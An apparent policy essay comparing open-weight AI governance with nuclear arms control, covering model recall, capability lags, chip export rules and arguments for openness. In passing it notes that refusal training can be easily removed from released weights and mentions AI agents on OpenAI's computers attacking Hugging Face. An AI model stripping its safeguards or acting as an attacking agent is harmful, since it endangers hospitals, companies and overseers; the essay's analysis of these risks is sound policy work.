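The most serious loss is probably the ability to recall a model, because recall is how people correct mistakes they didn't foresee. The US government could take its unsafe missiles off alert bombers in 1990 because it knew where every one was. The developer of a closed model can similarly fix a flaw for all its customers at once. After an open release, the developer can only publish a better version, and the people most likely to exploit the flaw are the least likely to switch to it.

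The number of actors matters even if nearly all of them are harmless. Suppose that one holder in 100,000 would use a dangerous technology to cause a disaster. With nine holders, the number of nuclear states, the chance of a disaster is about 0.01%. If a million people downloaded an open model, one would expect ten disasters. This comparison overstates the risk from open models in one way, since a single warhead does far more damage than a single copy of any model available today. Still, with so many holders, a hotline between two capitals does little to prevent the misuse of open models.

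Retaliation fails because identifying the model used in an attack does almost nothing to identify the attacker. An early-warning radar can trace a missile back to where it came from, but a criminal in one country can run a Chinese model on a rented server in another and attack a hospital in a third. Uncertainty about the attacker also makes it easier to mistake a crime or an accident for a state attack. Klyman and Piliero suggest holding countries responsible for what their companies do, as the Outer Space Treaty does. Such a rule could make governments more careful about letting companies release dangerous models, but it would not deter anyone who already had a copy.

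A developer can put off these losses by releasing a model in stages. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 but published the weights only on 4 November. Until then, it could still have withdrawn the model if users had found something alarming. A few weeks is a short trial, but it has few drawbacks and takes place when many people are trying the model for the first time.

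### How far behind are open models?

The best open models trail the best closed ones by months, and they would matter less if the lag were years. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag as the time since a public closed model first reached an open model's score on an index of general ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was only 64 days when its weights were released, but it grew because the lag is counted to the current date. The research group Epoch AI put the average lag at three months in 2025 and four months for the first part of 2026.

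Open models lag further behind in hacking, the dangerous skill with the most evidence. AISI tested models on 70 short tasks and on simulated company networks, one of which requires a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. In July 2026 it found open models four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported a gap of six to seven months in *The Epoch Brief*, but cautioned that some scores came from only a few tests.

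| Measured by | Ability | Date | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | October 2025 | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI | General | May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI | Hacking | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Mantell and Stewart | Hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | General | December 2026 | 3 months |

These figures compare public models, so a company may have had the same ability in private for longer. AISI's simulated networks also had no defenders, which makes them easier to attack than a well-run company's. But AISI didn't try to get the most out of the open models, so it probably underestimated their abilities slightly.

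Open models can become more dangerous even if they stay equally far behind the best models, because a hospital's exposure to attack depends on what the attacker's model can do. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports in December that the gap has broadly held, while the hacking ability of open models has risen. On three new simulated networks, Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June.

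Safeguards built into the models offer little protection. AISI says that anyone with the weights can often easily reverse the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, and that safeguards barely hindered its tests. Some models don't refuse such requests in the first place. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes an evaluation by the non-profit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2, a leading Chinese open model, refused none of the hacking or dual-use biology tasks it received.

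In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the agency attributes the lower cost of attacks largely to hacking software that people combine with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers sell unauthorised access to closed models, so keeping a model's weights private doesn't fully prevent criminals from using it. The NCSC did not say how many attacks used open models and how many used resold access. It said that the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

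### Is computing power the uranium of AI?

If nobody can count models, governments might count the chips that train them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known case for this. Chips are physical objects, so a government can count them, deny them to someone, and estimate how much computation they can do. Training a leading model takes so many chips that the data centre is hard to hide, and only a handful of companies design and make the best chips. Sastry and colleagues argue that governments could use these features to see who is building advanced AI, direct resources towards safer or more useful projects, and enforce rules.

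Like uranium, chips are dual-use because they are used in both harmless and dangerous products. They are also concentrated in a few countries. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimate that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. Hatz describes a proposal called Chips for Peace, in which countries would regulate their most advanced AI, share its benefits widely and restrict chip supplies to countries that refuse to join.

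The comparison weakens once training is over. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5, an earlier open model, took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a cluster of 10,000 chips would finish the job in about 17 days, while a single server with eight chips would need 57 years. Running the finished model takes far less computation. If each word takes about 10¹¹ operations, the same server can produce roughly 3,000 words a second even at a tenth of that efficiency. Controls on chips can therefore stop someone with one server from training such a model, but not from using it after release.

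They may still limit the scale of an attack. At 50 words a second each, that server could run about 60 agents at once. An attacker searching thousands of networks might want to run 10,000 agents, which would take more than 1,200 chips. A criminal group would have to rent or steal that much capacity, and a cloud company might notice.

Physics also fixes how much uranium a bomb needs, whereas AI developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. In an extreme example from Epoch AI's data, xAI's Grok 4 scored 147 on Epoch's index in July 2025 after an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ training operations, and Kimi K2.5 scored 148 six months later with about one eighty-sixth as many. Epoch labels the Grok estimate speculative, and OpenAI's GPT-5 needed far less computation than Grok 4 for a slightly higher score, so the usual saving is smaller. But a rule that covered only models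 trained with more than a fixed amount of computation would still miss more dangerous models every year.

Unlike uranium enrichment, AI training can be done over the internet, using chips in another country. Chinese companies did this by renting Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop them. It requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026).

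The rule is a good test of the uranium idea because it targets the use of chips rather than their location. To obey it, a data centre has to know who its customers really are. A Chinese developer might evade it by renting through a foreign front company, or by splitting its work among several providers to stay below the threshold. If the rule works anyway, Chinese developers should release new models more slowly. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026) cites unnamed sources saying Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. It is too early to tell whether that will happen.

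Even complete success would have a limited effect on open models. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro fifteen days before the rule took effect, and no licence requirement can bring them back. American companies can still train open models on American chips. Amazon's Ergo is about three months behind Kimi by Raschka's measure, so without the Chinese models the best open model would be roughly six months behind the closed leader instead of three. The extra three months would be useful to defenders, but nuclear controls have slowed some countries by decades.

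A chip regime that included China would be more effective, but the nuclear precedent is discouraging. Hatz cites Boudreaux and colleagues, who argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once both superpowers were vulnerable and saw a shared interest in stopping the spread of weapons. The new American rule is meant to hold back China, one of the two countries that would have to cooperate.

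### The case for openness

Most people lost very little through nuclear secrecy, because they had no use for a warhead, but they lose a lot when developers keep AI models closed. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and farmers in East Africa who diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a model that runs on a phone without a signal. AISI, despite its warnings, lists similar benefits, including that organisations can run open models privately, adapt them, and rely on them without fear that the provider will change or withdraw them.

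Openness can also improve safety. Outside investigators could study the Hugging Face attack only on OpenAI's terms, but anyone can study an open model for as long as they like and publish what they find. Some safety research, including work by AISI's own transparency team, requires access to a model's weights. A hospital or a small government can use an open model to search its software for flaws without sending that software to a foreign company. If only a few companies had models that could do this, other defenders would depend on those companies' prices and priorities.

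This argument is strongest for faults that outsiders can discover and users can fix. It is weaker for dangerous knowledge in the model itself, since discovering that knowledge doesn't remove it from existing copies. Publishing weights also doesn't reveal everything a researcher would want. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the full account of training data required by the usual definition of open-source AI.

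Defenders of openness say that critics should measure marginal risk, meaning the harm that people do with an open model beyond what they could do with search engines, existing hacking tools and closed models. For example, a model that can explain how to pick a lock adds little risk where locksmiths' manuals are already common. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) sets out how to estimate marginal risk. An analyst first has to specify the attack, how common it already is and how well existing defences cope with it, and only then ask what the open model adds and how easily people could defend themselves.

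The AI researcher Nathan Lambert applied similar reasoning to Claude Mythos, the model whose hacking skills led Anthropic to restrict access in April 2026. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) defends his earlier claim that an accidental open release of Mythos would have been bad, but "more like an acceleration than a step change in risk". His evidence was that GLM-5.3, an open model he considers about as capable, had been available for over a month without any visible catastrophe. An attacker who finds a flaw in a web browser, for instance, still has to get victims to visit a malicious website.

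Lambert now mostly stands by the claim but is "nervous about it" after a wave of serious software vulnerabilities, known as "Black October", that came between the first article and the second. A month is a short time to judge a permanent release. Officials also once cited the absence of disaster as a reason to delay safer warheads.

Marginal risk can be large even if attackers learn nothing new. Suppose that without AI they make 1,000 attempts a month and 2% succeed, so 20 organisations suffer a breach. Cheap AI leaves the success rate at 2% but lets them make 5,000 attempts, which gives 100 breaches, so the marginal harm of AI is 80 breaches. This fits the NCSC's finding of faster and cheaper attacks on familiar weaknesses. But if attackers could have made 4,000 attempts anyway by using closed models through resellers, open models account for only 20 of the 80 extra breaches. Nobody has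 the real numbers, which is a serious gap in the cases both for and against open models.

**Concentration of power.** To keep released model weights from private users, a government would have to police ordinary computers and storage drives, which is much more intrusive than guarding warheads. If it required licences before release, large companies could meet the requirements more easily than universities or volunteers. Hatz reports a similar objection that control by a club of advanced states would deepen global inequality, as critics say the nuclear regime has done. The Non-Proliferation Treaty at least left other countries free to build reactors, whereas countries shut out of advanced AI would lose its uses in medicine, software and education as well as in weapons.

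Concentrating AI in the hands of a few owners may also be dangerous in itself. Much of the argument for sabotaging AI projects comes from the fear that one state will gain a decisive lead. Open models reduce that fear somewhat because nobody can monopolise them, though the owner of the best closed model still keeps a lead of several months.

The concentration argument is strong against a general ban, and Mozilla says that Washington debated a ban in 2026 and rejected it. The argument is less convincing against a rule that covers only a few models that pose a specific, severe danger. Governments already restrict dangerous viruses without handing control of all biology to a few companies.

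**Resilience.** Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, want societies to prepare for powerful AI to be widely available. They regard advanced AI as transformative, but expect the pace of human and organisational change to limit its effects more than the pace of technical progress. They favour a broad set of defences, of which alignment is only one, and call resilience the most neglected.

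Resilience means that an attack does less damage and the victim recovers faster. A hospital with good backups can restore its records after a break-in, whether the attacker used an open model, a stolen one or none at all. Nuclear policy has no equivalent, because civil defence could do little for a city hit by a hydrogen bomb, and governments had to concentrate on preventing use. Most AI misuse so far is survivable, and the NCSC's view that good practice would stop nearly all the attacks it has seen strongly supports Kapoor and colleagues.

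However, the slow institutions they describe may adapt later than attackers do. A hospital may need months to approve and install an update, while a criminal group of five people can adopt a new model in an afternoon. Bogaart and colleagues report a test in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each, using fixes that Firefox's developers had written but users had not yet received. The NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, David Chismon, likewise expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term. Resilience also works better against reversible harms, such as the loss of a database that a company can restore from a backup, than against deaths that occur before a vaccine is ready.

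The case for openness is strong for the models and harms seen up to late 2026, but it gets weaker as a model approaches the ability to help cause mass death. A developer can still release a model after keeping it closed for three more months, but can't take it back after releasing it too early. Supporters of openness can fairly reply that a company may extend a delay indefinitely, so a delay should come with a stated test that the model has to pass before release.

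### What works only for closed models

Several nuclear ideas fit closed models fairly well but fail once a model's weights are released, because they depend on an owner who can act or whom others can pressure. A company that holds every copy can require two people to approve any access to the weights, lock dangerous functions, watch for suspicious users and withdraw a model that misbehaves. Governments can set it a deadline for reporting accidents, and a rival can threaten its data centres.

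Counting copies doesn't work for closed models either, because a thief can copy a model without anything going missing from the developer's inventory. It is also difficult to certify what a model will do, whether or not it is openly released.

One-point safety might work as a model for both general-purpose AI and openly released models, because it comes from the design of the warhead's core and holds no matter who has the weapon. A developer can try to do the same by leaving dangerous biological knowledge out of the training data, so that every copy of the model lacks it. The analogy is imperfect because someone with the right data and skill could teach the model that knowledge later, whereas a thief can't easily reshape a warhead's core. But that still takes an attacker much more work than removing a refusal.

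Safeguards on closed models also become less useful over time, unlike locks on nuclear weapons. A PAL on an American bomb still stops a thief from using that bomb after another country builds its own. A safeguard that stops criminals from using a closed model to hack loses most of its value once an equally skilled open model appears, which by current measurements takes about four to seven months. AISI regards this gap as time for defenders to prepare. If a new closed model finds 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software and developers can fix 150 a month, 100 will remain unfixed if the open equivalent arrives after six months, and 550 if it arrives after three.

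Safeguards against a company's own accidents last longer. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on OpenAI's computers, and better isolation and monitoring there would have stopped them regardless of which models other companies had published. Developers usually keep the most advanced systems closed when they first test them, so fail-safe design, limits on access and prompt reporting can still apply when people understand a new model least. If the developer later publishes the weights, anyone with enough chips can run a copy of the model and repeat the test without these safeguards.
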